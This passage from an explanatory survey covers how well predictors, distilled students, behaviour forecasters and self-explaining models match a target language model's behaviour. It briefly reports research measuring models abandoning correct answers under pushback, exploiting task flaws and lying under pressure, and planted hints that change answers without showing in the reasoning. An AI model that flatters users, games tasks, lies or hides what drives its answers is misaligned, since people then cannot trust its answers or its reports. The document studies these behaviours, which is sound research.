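Predictor C gives refusals tiny probabilities, yet it scores best on both correlations because those probabilities are in the right order and roughly in proportion. Squaring a correlation also removes its sign, so a predictor that gave 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, exactly backwards, would have a squared correlation of 1.

Someone deciding which prompts to check by hand may need only their order, and C is excellent for that. But it would be useless for estimating how many requests the target will refuse.

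### Rare behaviours

Suppose a target refuses 20 of 1,000 requests. A predictor that never predicts a refusal agrees with it on 980 requests, or 98%. Another predictor correctly predicts 15 of the refusals, misses 5, and wrongly predicts 15 others. It makes 20 errors in total, so it also agrees 98% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* separates the two by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

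$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is what the predictor would get if it made the same number of refusal predictions but assigned them to requests at random. For the predictor that never predicts refusal, this is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. The other predictor predicts 30 refusals, so its expected agreement is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.9512, and its kappa is (0.98 − 0.9512)/(1 − 0.9512), or about 0.59.

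Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is, so values from different collections of prompts aren't comparable. If the target refused half of the 1,000 requests, and the second predictor caught three quarters of refusals and raised false alarms at the same rate as before, its kappa would be about 0.73. It helps to report misses and false alarms too. In the original example, half of this predictor's alarms are false, which matters to anyone who has to follow them up.

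Correlation is undefined for a predictor that always gives the same answer, because the formula divides by zero. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, on questions from various academic subjects. The model answered 0% for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation as zero in such cases.

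### The limit set by the target's randomness

A target model's words depend on random draws, so it may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If it answers "yes" 80% of the time, always predicting "yes" is right 80% of the time, and no predictor can do better without knowing the random draws.

Suppose the target answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Two runs of it will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If a researcher scores predictors by agreement with one recorded run, an exact copy of the target will therefore get 68% on average, while the rule "always yes" will get 80%. KL divergence, where lower is better, reverses this ranking because the copy scores zero and a predictor that is certain of "yes" scores infinity.

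Over many prompts, the highest agreement that any predictor can expect with single runs is the average of the target's largest probability on each prompt. The target's expected agreement with itself is the average of the sum of its squared probabilities:

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac1n\sum_i \max_y p_i(y),\qquad \text{self-agreement}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_y p_i(y)^2$$

A score of 78% would be poor for a target that always answers the same way, but close to perfect for this one.

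Running the target several times on each prompt and scoring predicted rates against observed ones removes much of the problem, but not all of it, because the observed rates are noisy. With ten runs and a true rate of 80%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

Researchers estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could be expected to have with noisy measurements. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts which problems a model will get better at with further training, borrows the method from neuroscience. The ceiling is √R, where R is the reliability of the measurements, meaning the correlation between repeated sets of them. A predictor with correlation ρ then explains ρ²/R of the explainable variation. The main ceilings in that study were around 0.89, so R was about 0.79. With that R, a predictor with a correlation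 of 0.6 would explain 36% of all the variation, but 45% of the explainable part.

The target's agreement with itself is also a useful yardstick for other models. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), a comparison of language models and human readers, GPT-5.4's "excess agreement" was 0.272 with its own second answer to the same prompt and 0.203 with Claude Opus 5, a model from a rival company. So a predictor can achieve much of the target's self-agreement without being fitted to the target.

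### Agreement because both models are right

Two people who each get 95% on an arithmetic test will give the same answer to most questions, even if they have never met. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their mistakes independently, the expected share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong is

$$a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

For two models that are each 95% accurate, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out, this is 90.5%.

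Stanton and colleagues give an example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, which happens if both are right on 55% and make the same mistake on the 5% that the third gets wrong. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because their correct answers overlap at least that much. Agreement alone would therefore make the 75% model look like a better imitation of the 95% model than the 55% model is, although neither was trained to imitate it.

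*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a correction called *error consistency* to compare image classifiers with people. It has the same form as kappa, but takes the expected agreement from the formula above. Zero means their errors overlap as much as those of independent models would. A positive value means they tend to fail on the same inputs, and a negative value on different ones.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. Goel and colleagues fix this with a measure called CAPA. Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Its expected agreement assumes that each model always gives the correct option the probability it gives correct options on average, and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones.

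Cohen's kappa doesn't correct for accuracy. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options, and their mistakes are independent and evenly spread. They agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81.3%, of questions. If each picks A, B, C and D equally often, the expected agreement under Cohen's kappa is 25%, which gives a kappa of 0.75. CAPA is 0 because its expected agreement accounts for accuracy and is also 81.3%. Kappa is the natural choice for refusals, which have no answer key, but on exam questions it can make accurate models seem more similar than they are.

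One can also hold the correct answer fixed and measure the remaining agreement, which is often much lower. But some of that agreement may be common to capable models in general. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for accuracy.

The same problem arises for behaviour with no correct answer, because many chatbots behave similarly. Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 models on nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as giving in to pushback, exploiting flaws in a task, and lying under pressure. They predicted each model's rates from the average of the other models' rates, and these predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the target's behaviour. When the models predicted their own rates after seeing the exact test questions, the correlation was only 0.24.

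They also estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others', and c is the noise ceiling, the share that is both measurable and specific to the model is

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

The estimate was about 0.04 for which academic subjects are hard for a model, and reached about 0.97 on tests of whether models acting as agents follow a policy. So a predictor could do very well on the academic subjects without containing anything specific to its target. The estimate depends on which other models are in the pool, and Blandfort and Pawar use it only to rank the evaluations.

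For a reader with an explanation, the corresponding comparison is uplift.

### Students that don't match their teachers

*Distillation* trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It is usually used to make a model that takes less compute to run, but the student is also a surrogate for the teacher, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Stanton and colleagues note that people have used distillation to turn opaque models into more interpretable ones, which only works if the student matches the teacher.

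To measure how much of a student's agreement comes from its own teacher, researchers distilled a second student in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher and compared both students with the first teacher. If both agree with it equally often, they do so because they are good at the task. In experiments with image classifiers, the second student's rate of agreement with the first teacher was often nearly as high as that of the student trained to imitate it.

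Matching worked in an easy case. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then used a much larger set of images to distil it into a student with the same architecture. The student's predictions matched the teacher's on over 99% of test images. The teacher was only about 85% accurate, so the student also reproduced many of its errors.

The student matched its teacher much less closely when both were a larger network, ResNet-56, classifying photographs from 100 categories. The two had the same design, so the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. Even with 50,000 synthetic images added, they agreed on less than 80% of test images. As agreement rose, the student's accuracy fell, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher and could be so only by disagreeing with it.

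Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations. The first, which they call a problem of *identifiability*, was that the training inputs didn't contain enough information to tell a good copy from a bad one. If so, more or better inputs should help. With a teacher made of five networks, they tried rotating, recolouring and blending the photographs. The best method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping. Giving the student photographs the teacher had never seen also helped only slightly.

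The evidence was much stronger for the second explanation, *optimisation*, meaning that training failed to find a matching student even though one existed. With the most heavily altered photographs, the student agreed with the teacher on only 60% of the inputs it was trained on. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training inputs was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

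Because the student and teacher had the same design, copying the teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement. Stanton and colleagues started the student's training from a mixture of those weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. A low fidelity score therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate is too simple to imitate its target, since the researcher may have failed to fit it.

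In a smaller experiment on text, a network that classified film reviews was 79.4% accurate, its student was 80.4% accurate, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. Independent models with those accuracies would agree on about 67.8%, so the error consistency is about 0.58. The student had clearly learned something from its teacher, or from the training data they shared, but the raw agreement overstates how closely it copied the teacher.

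*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later also found that agreement between students and teachers was always below 100%. When training data were scarce, though, students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation.

### Distilled language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested the students on 19 tasks. They measured whether student and teacher gave the same final answer and, separately, how similar their written reasoning was.

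Distillation usually raised agreement between student and teacher on final answers. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, distilled from the 14-billion-weight version, agreement rose from 73.7% to 84.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The 73.7% is the right baseline because the student had already been trained on similar problems in the ordinary way, so most of the agreement existed before distillation.

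Accuracy explains much of that starting level of agreement. Before distillation, a small Llama student model agreed with its teacher on 62.5% of MultiArith problems, and the student was right on 64.0% of them and the teacher on 94.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 60.5% of the problems, which accounts for nearly all the agreement. After distillation, agreement rose to 71.5%, but the student had also become more accurate.

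Ramesh and colleagues conclude that students that perform well often disagree with their teachers. Across students, the rank correlation between performance and agreement with the teacher was −0.63 on MultiArith and −0.37 on another maths dataset, and was not statistically significant on the other four. But "performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, because the same analysis gives a correlation of −0.66 between performance and size on maths, even though the larger students are clearly more accurate. Small students improve the most but still make the most mistakes, so their agreement with the teacher is relatively low. That could produce the negative correlations even if every student became more accurate by copying its teacher.

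The comparison of written reasoning used BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's BLEU score from 47.3 to 51.4. The scores had almost no relation to students' performance. One student scored high because it followed its teacher's steps, but it wrote 37 instead of 33 and got the answer wrong. Another gave the right answer after writing entirely different steps from its teacher's. BLEU measures the wording of the reasoning, and neither student nor teacher necessarily reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

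Researchers can also compare the models one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 student with a 32-billion-weight teacher this way on maths problems. They also measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric variant of KL that compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two.

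| Student | Same most likely token as the teacher | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the teacher | 93.58% | 0.01701 |
| Trained to reproduce the teacher's responses | 94.25% | 0.01720 |
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | 93.82% | 0.01468 |

An agreement of 94% is weak evidence that distillation worked, because the untrained student had 93.6%. The student with the highest agreement was also the furthest from the teacher by divergence. At points where a response could go several ways, its next-word distribution had become much more concentrated than those of the other two students. The differences are small, and Dong and colleagues tested each student on text it had written, so the three rows come from different inputs.

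Loss of uncertainty can be a problem even when the student learns from probabilities. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came at points of high uncertainty, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Training used KL divergence from student to teacher, which only lightly penalises the student for missing alternatives to which the teacher gives probability.

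A predictor can also agree with its target on most single tokens and still produce very different responses. At 94% agreement, about six tokens in every hundred would differ, and any of them could change the rest of the response. For this reason, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token comparison a local notion of fidelity and compares complete responses instead. Agreement on ordinary tasks also may not extend to other behaviour. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites work in which compressing a model changed its social biases, but standard performance measures did not show the change. Someone studying a target's biases through a distilled copy would need to measure agreement on those biases.

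### What a close linear surrogate can miss

People often want an explanation of a model to reveal why the model is good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a surrogate with high fidelity does this, using small networks that predict numbers from columns of data. For each network f, Eshbaugh fitted the linear surrogate g that came closest to its outputs, and defined the network's *linearity score* as the R² of that surrogate:

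$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Eshbaugh also fitted an ordinary linear regression to the true values, to see what a simple model could achieve without the network.

The first dataset was artificial, with y equal to x sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network predicted y with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary regression and the surrogate both scored about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01, as expected, because no straight line resembles this curve.

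On the second dataset, which contained medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely. But for predicting the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the ordinary regression 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67.

The surrogate's high fidelity is less impressive because the network was only modestly better than a linear model. A surrogate that misses only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs can still miss most of what made the network worth using. It would be useful to know how well the ordinary regression predicts the network's outputs, a comparison Wood-Doughty and colleagues made for their medical codes.

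Eshbaugh attributes the result to patterns that a linear model can't represent. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary regression, which is also linear. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of patient, then with enough data the best linear fit to its outputs would match the best linear fit to the costs. So the surrogate must have reproduced some of the network's errors, or the gap must come from how the models were fitted and tested.

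The third experiment tested a change in the inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The errors below are root mean squared errors against the actual prices.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
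| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and at the top. However, it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately at the top. Fidelity didn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on the actual prices.

This is a fault only if one wants to learn about house prices. The worrying result for predicting the network is in the row for the lowest tenth, where the surrogate's fidelity fell by more than half while the network remained almost as accurate as before.

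## Forecasters trained on a model's own behaviour

A surrogate has to be simple enough for people to read, which limits how much of a language model's behaviour it can match. A predictor that nobody needs to read can be as large as the model it predicts. Levy and colleagues took this approach with their behaviour forecasters.

The forecasters' targets are reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before they answer. Reading that reasoning can mislead. In several earlier studies, hints planted in a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Running the target again on edited prompts is a more reliable way to find out what an answer depended on, but each run is slow and expensive.

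### Two forecasts from one run

A target model M receives a prompt P, writes reasoning R and gives an answer A. The forecaster takes this one record as input and estimates, without running M again, a quantity b(M, P, A) that depends on how M would answer P or edited versions of P in other runs.

*Rerun consistency* is the probability that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. To produce labels for training, Levy and colleagues ran the target ten times on each prompt. If c of the n usable runs gave the answer in question, the label is

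$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

Suppose eight of ten runs end in "true" and two in "false". A record that ends in "true" gets a label of 7/9 (0.78), and one that ends in "false" gets 1/9 (0.11).

*Counterfactual sensitivity* is how much removing one part of the prompt reduces the rate at which the target gives its original answer. If that rate is c with the full prompt and c<sub>−s</sub> without part s, the label is

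$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{c-c_{-s}}{c}\right)$$

If the target gives its answer in nine runs out of ten, but in only three out of ten after a sentence is removed, the sentence's label is 0.67, the relative drop. Levy and colleagues used only prompts on which the target gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, so that random variation would not look like an effect of the removal.

These labels are attributions, like ContextCite's sentence weights, but a forecaster needs extra queries to the target model only to build its training data. Those queries add up quickly, since labelling one prompt with ten removable parts takes 110 runs.

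The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are public, so Levy and colleagues could check that the data did not include the test questions. They took prompts from three datasets: FEVEROUS, where the task is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim; RuleTaker, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of artificial facts and rules; and TreeCut, a set of maths word problems. They used only the first two for a second target, Qwen3.5-2B, because its reasoning on TreeCut was too long.

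### Turning a language model into a forecaster

Levy and colleagues start the forecaster as a copy of the target's weights. They add a *prediction head*, a small network that turns the copy's *activations* (the numbers it computes at each token) into a forecast, and train the copy and the head together.

To forecast rerun consistency, the head combines activations from the whole record into one number. It learns 12 ways of weighting the tokens, and training minimises the squared error of its forecasts.

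Counterfactual sensitivity requires a score for each part of the prompt. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's activations don't depend on the reasoning or answer that follows. Levy and colleagues therefore add a second copy of the prompt after the answer. A head produces a value at each token of this copy, and each part's score is the average value over its tokens, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

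### Comparison with models that read the reasoning

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same records and forecast the same outcomes without training on the target model. The table gives the rank correlations between the forecasts and the labels.

| Target and forecast | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
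| OLMo, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |

The forecaster outperformed the readers in every comparison while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. But its lead on OLMo's counterfactual sensitivity was small, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.068 for its advantage over Claude.

The forecaster's larger lead on OLMo's rerun consistency comes mostly from RuleTaker, where it scored 0.627, compared with 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude. On FEVEROUS, Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster, 0.607 to 0.580. None of them did well on TreeCut, where the forecaster's 0.140 was the best score.

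The forecaster had also trained on thousands of labelled records, while the readers had only a choice of three wordings for their instructions. The readers could not know, for example, how stable OLMo's answers usually are on logic puzzles. So the comparison shows that training on a target's behaviour helps, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster learned to find something in the reasoning that the readers missed.

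### Where the information comes from

To find out what the forecaster relied on, Levy and colleagues trained versions that were given only part of the record. These are the rank correlations for OLMo.

| What the forecaster sees, in order | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning, answer, prompt | 0.723 | 0.554 |
| Prompt, answer, prompt | 0.714 | – |
| Prompt, reasoning, answer | 0.578 | 0.568 |
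| Prompt, answer | – | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |

When Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning, rerun consistency fell from 0.568 to 0.316, but counterfactual sensitivity fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. Each figure comes from a single training run. They write that removing the reasoning "hurts both tasks substantially", but this is true only of rerun consistency.

Two other rows give an idea of how much such figures vary by chance. Without the second copy of the prompt, the forecaster presumably has to score each part before it reaches the reasoning and the answer, so it has no more information than a forecaster that sees only the prompt. Yet the two scored 0.578 and 0.567, a larger gap than the one between forecasters with and without the reasoning.

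The big improvement, from 0.567 to 0.714, comes from adding the answer and the second copy of the prompt together. The second copy may account for much of it, because it lets the forecaster score each part after processing the whole prompt. In a logic puzzle, for example, whether a fact matters can depend on a later rule. Testing a version given the prompt twice but no answer would separate the two effects, but Levy and colleagues don't report one.

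So the forecaster seems to predict counterfactual sensitivity mostly from the prompt. It could do this by learning which evidence bears on a claim, and a person could judge that without having seen OLMo's behaviour. Testing OLMo's forecaster on Qwen's behaviour would show how much of what it learned is specific to OLMo, but the paper doesn't include that test either.

The reasoning clearly helps with rerun consistency, though perhaps through crude cues. A forecaster that started from random weights instead of OLMo's still scored 0.477, well above both readers. It trained on about 19,000 records, far too little text to learn English from, so it probably used features such as the length of the reasoning or which dataset the prompt came from.

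### New datasets and planted hints

Levy and colleagues also trained forecasters on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, both before and after training them further on it for up to about 600 steps. The last column below gives the score of whichever reader did better on that dataset.

| Forecast and held-out dataset | Before | After | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
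| Counterfactual sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Rerun consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Rerun consistency, RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 |
| Rerun consistency, TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 |

Before the further training, the forecaster did worse than the better reader in five of six cases. On RuleTaker, its forecasts of rerun consistency were almost unrelated to the actual consistency. Its scores were much better after that training, but by then the dataset was no longer new to it.

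Trained forecasters did better when the test data differed less from their training data. On claims involving numbers, a forecaster trained on the rest of FEVEROUS scored 0.565 for counterfactual sensitivity, compared with 0.463 for Claude and 0.322 for GPT-5.4.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a hint about the answer, and the task was to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without the hint. A forecaster trained first on counterfactual sensitivity and then on hints scored 0.800, Claude scored 0.768, and a forecaster trained only on hints scored 0.732. The scores come from only 122 questions, so the ranking is uncertain.

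### Training a model to explain itself

The forecaster did better when it started from OLMo's weights than from random weights. The experiment did not test the weights of another trained language model, which might have worked just as well. If they worked less well, that would suggest *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

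Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to explain the same target. They used three tasks:

- **Describing features.** A feature is a direction in the target's activations that responds to certain text. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer receives the direction as if it were a word in its prompt, and writes the description.
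- **Predicting the effect of changed activations.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's next word changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of removed text.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether and how the answer would change without it.

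Only feature descriptions look like ordinary explanations. The answers to the other two tasks are forecasts written as sentences.

For the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model rated how well each description matched a reference description. Li and colleagues also tried whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. For whole activations, the score is the correlation between where a description implies the direction should be active and where it is active. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

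| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. With 0.8% of the training features, it did about as well as the method in the last row with all of them.

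However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B equally well, so models with activations similar to the target's share its advantage. The 70B model also did much better when Li and colleagues first trained a conversion between its activations and the target's, so part of its disadvantage came from receiving the activations in an unfamiliar form.

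Li and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation in the other two tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 64.0% of the effects of changing its own activations, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, predicted 54.1%. Qwen still got 59.9% right when it was not given the copied activation, so it could predict most of these effects from the rest of its input.

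### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

Other studies disagree about whether privileged access exists. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped readers predict the models' behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reported privileged access in leading models, though it didn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

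Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites another negative result, in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their outputs are) than at guessing other models'.

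Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent cases of privileged access have a simpler explanation. In one earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to the activations they produced in a model, then showed the model some labelled examples. The model could label new sentences fairly well, and the researchers took this as evidence that it could inspect its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. These matched or outperformed the model, so the task didn't require access to anything inside the model.

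This control serves the same purpose as the prompt-only forecaster. The objection applies less to Li and colleagues' comparison between explainers, because every explainer gets the same question about the same target. But one explainer can still be better at the task for reasons unrelated to access.

Even a model with real privileged access to its own behaviour may not understand why it behaves as it does. Singh and colleagues point out that it could predict its behaviour just by simulating what it would do. An outside observer can't do that without a copy of the model.

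### Introspective coupling

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Li and colleagues trained their explainers to describe a fixed copy of the original model, so the explanations might be accurate for the original but not for the explainers after training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked at what happens to explanations when behaviour drifts in this way. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change without a hint, always using labels from the original model. The training minimised

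$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here p is the model being trained and p<sub>0</sub> is the original model. The first term rewards the model for giving the correct explanation e in reply to a question q about removing the hint. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the model's answers y to ordinary prompts x close to the original model's.

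The model's answers still drifted somewhat. Its explanations matched its new behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour only 78.5%, even though every label described the original. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the new one 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. It also appeared when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit (82%) and when it decided whether to refuse requests (63%).

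To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's behaviour and explanations. This copy predicted the new model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the new model's accuracy in predicting itself.

They propose that when the model reports on its answers, it reuses the computation that produces them. As long as its behaviour stays close to the original's, it can get the right label by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting that. When its behaviour shifts, the report shifts too. This fits what happened without the second term, when behaviour drifted much further and the explanations matched the original model better than they matched the new one.

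Guo and colleagues tested the mechanism by copying activations from one prompt to another. The effect on the model's answer with the hint present correlated with the effect on its explanation at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term and 0.20 for the original model. But the explanation has to predict the answer without the hint, and for that answer the correlation appeared in only one direction of copying, which Guo and colleagues can't explain.

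The training labels can come from a different model. Llama-3.1-8B's labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's. Its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

Coupling also extended to newly learned behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense science questions without training it to explain them. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of those questions, while a model that had not learned the answers did no better than chance.

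It isn't clear when coupling occurs. Most of the experiments suggest that the labels have to agree with the model's current behaviour about 70% of the time for this to happen. But with larger training steps, behaviour drifted far from the labels and the coupling grew stronger. Each model also trained on a single task with a fixed form of question.

Karvonen and colleagues may have found no privileged access partly because their tasks were narrow. A model can work out a one-letter answer while processing the question, but it can't work out a long reply without writing it. The weaker result for refusals, which depend on a full written response, fits this guess.

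### Whether a forecaster explains anything

Levy and colleagues' method arguably counts as an explanation, although they present it as a way to bypass explanation. Douglas treats an explanation as a tool for reaching new predictions, and the forecaster makes such predictions about prompts that nobody has edited or rerun. Its sensitivity scores also estimate the same kind of quantity as ContextCite's weights, which people readily accept as explanations. A user who learns that an answer would probably change without the third piece of evidence has learned something about what the answer depends on. And because the training labels come from actually removing evidence, the scores are estimates of causal effects, unlike a barometer reading, which is only correlated with the weather it predicts.

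But this argument applies to the scores, not to the network that produces them. It also works for only one of the two forecasts. A user can tell from a rerun consistency of 0.3 that an answer is unstable, but not why.

The forecaster also doesn't give a user a rule to apply to new cases. Someone who knows that a chatbot declines questions about explosives can apply that rule to a question about fireworks, and can see that it has little to do with a question about tax. The forecaster predicts only what it was trained to predict, and predicting the effect of hints took new labels and more training. Its output also doesn't show when its predictions are unreliable. The version with a rank correlation of 0.005 on RuleTaker still produced a number between 0 and 1 for every record.

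The forecaster is not an explanation by Douglas's standard of making a complicated world manageable, because it began as a copy of the target and is just as hard to understand. It can still help someone decide which answers to send for human review, provided the prompts resemble the training data. To investigate why the target gave a particular answer, a user could choose parts of the prompt to remove based on the sensitivity scores, then run the target without those parts to see whether the answer changes.

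## Predictors that must answer from a short list of concepts

Levy and colleagues' behaviour forecaster gives a number but no reason for it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to train a predictor that also shows what its answers are based on. An *encoder* turns the target model's activations into a few *concepts* for each token, and a *decoder* answers questions about the target's behaviour using only those concepts. This restriction is called a *bottleneck*, and people can inspect the concepts that pass through it.

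### From activations to concepts

The target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. At its layer 15, about halfway through its computation, it has 4,096 numbers for each token. The encoder has 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in the space of those numbers. It scores how strongly the activations point in each direction, keeps the 16 highest scores for each token and sets the others to zero. If a<sup>(i)</sup> stands for the activations at token i, the decoder receives

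$$a'^{(i)} = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

W<sub>enc</sub> has one row per concept, b<sub>enc</sub> shifts each concept's score, and TopK keeps the 16 largest scores and sets the rest to 0. If there were only four concepts and TopK kept two, scores of 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and −1 would become 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. W<sub>emb</sub> converts the result back into 4,096 numbers, which the decoder takes in as if they were a token in its prompt. The decoder therefore gets the strength of each remaining concept as well as its identity.

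The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. Training keeps the copied weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. The decoder receives the concepts, then a question in ordinary English, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?"

### Training on web pages

Few questions about activations have known answers, so Huang and colleagues did most of the training on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into a *prefix*, a *middle* and a *suffix* of 16 tokens each. The target processes the prefix and the middle, and the encoder turns its activations at the middle tokens into concepts, c. The decoder then predicts each token of the suffix from c and the suffix tokens before it. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

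$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p_D\bigl(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,c\bigr)$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the suffix's t-th token and p<sub>D</sub> is the probability the decoder gives it. Suppose the prefix says that a woman moved to Lisbon, and the middle describes the bakery she opened. The decoder receives neither text. But if the activations at the middle tokens still carry the name of the city, the encoder can pass on a concept for Portugal, and the decoder can give "custard tarts" a higher probability.

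Many concepts fall out of use unless training is designed to prevent it. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues kept over 90% of the concepts in use by adding a term to the loss that pushes unused concepts towards activations they almost match.

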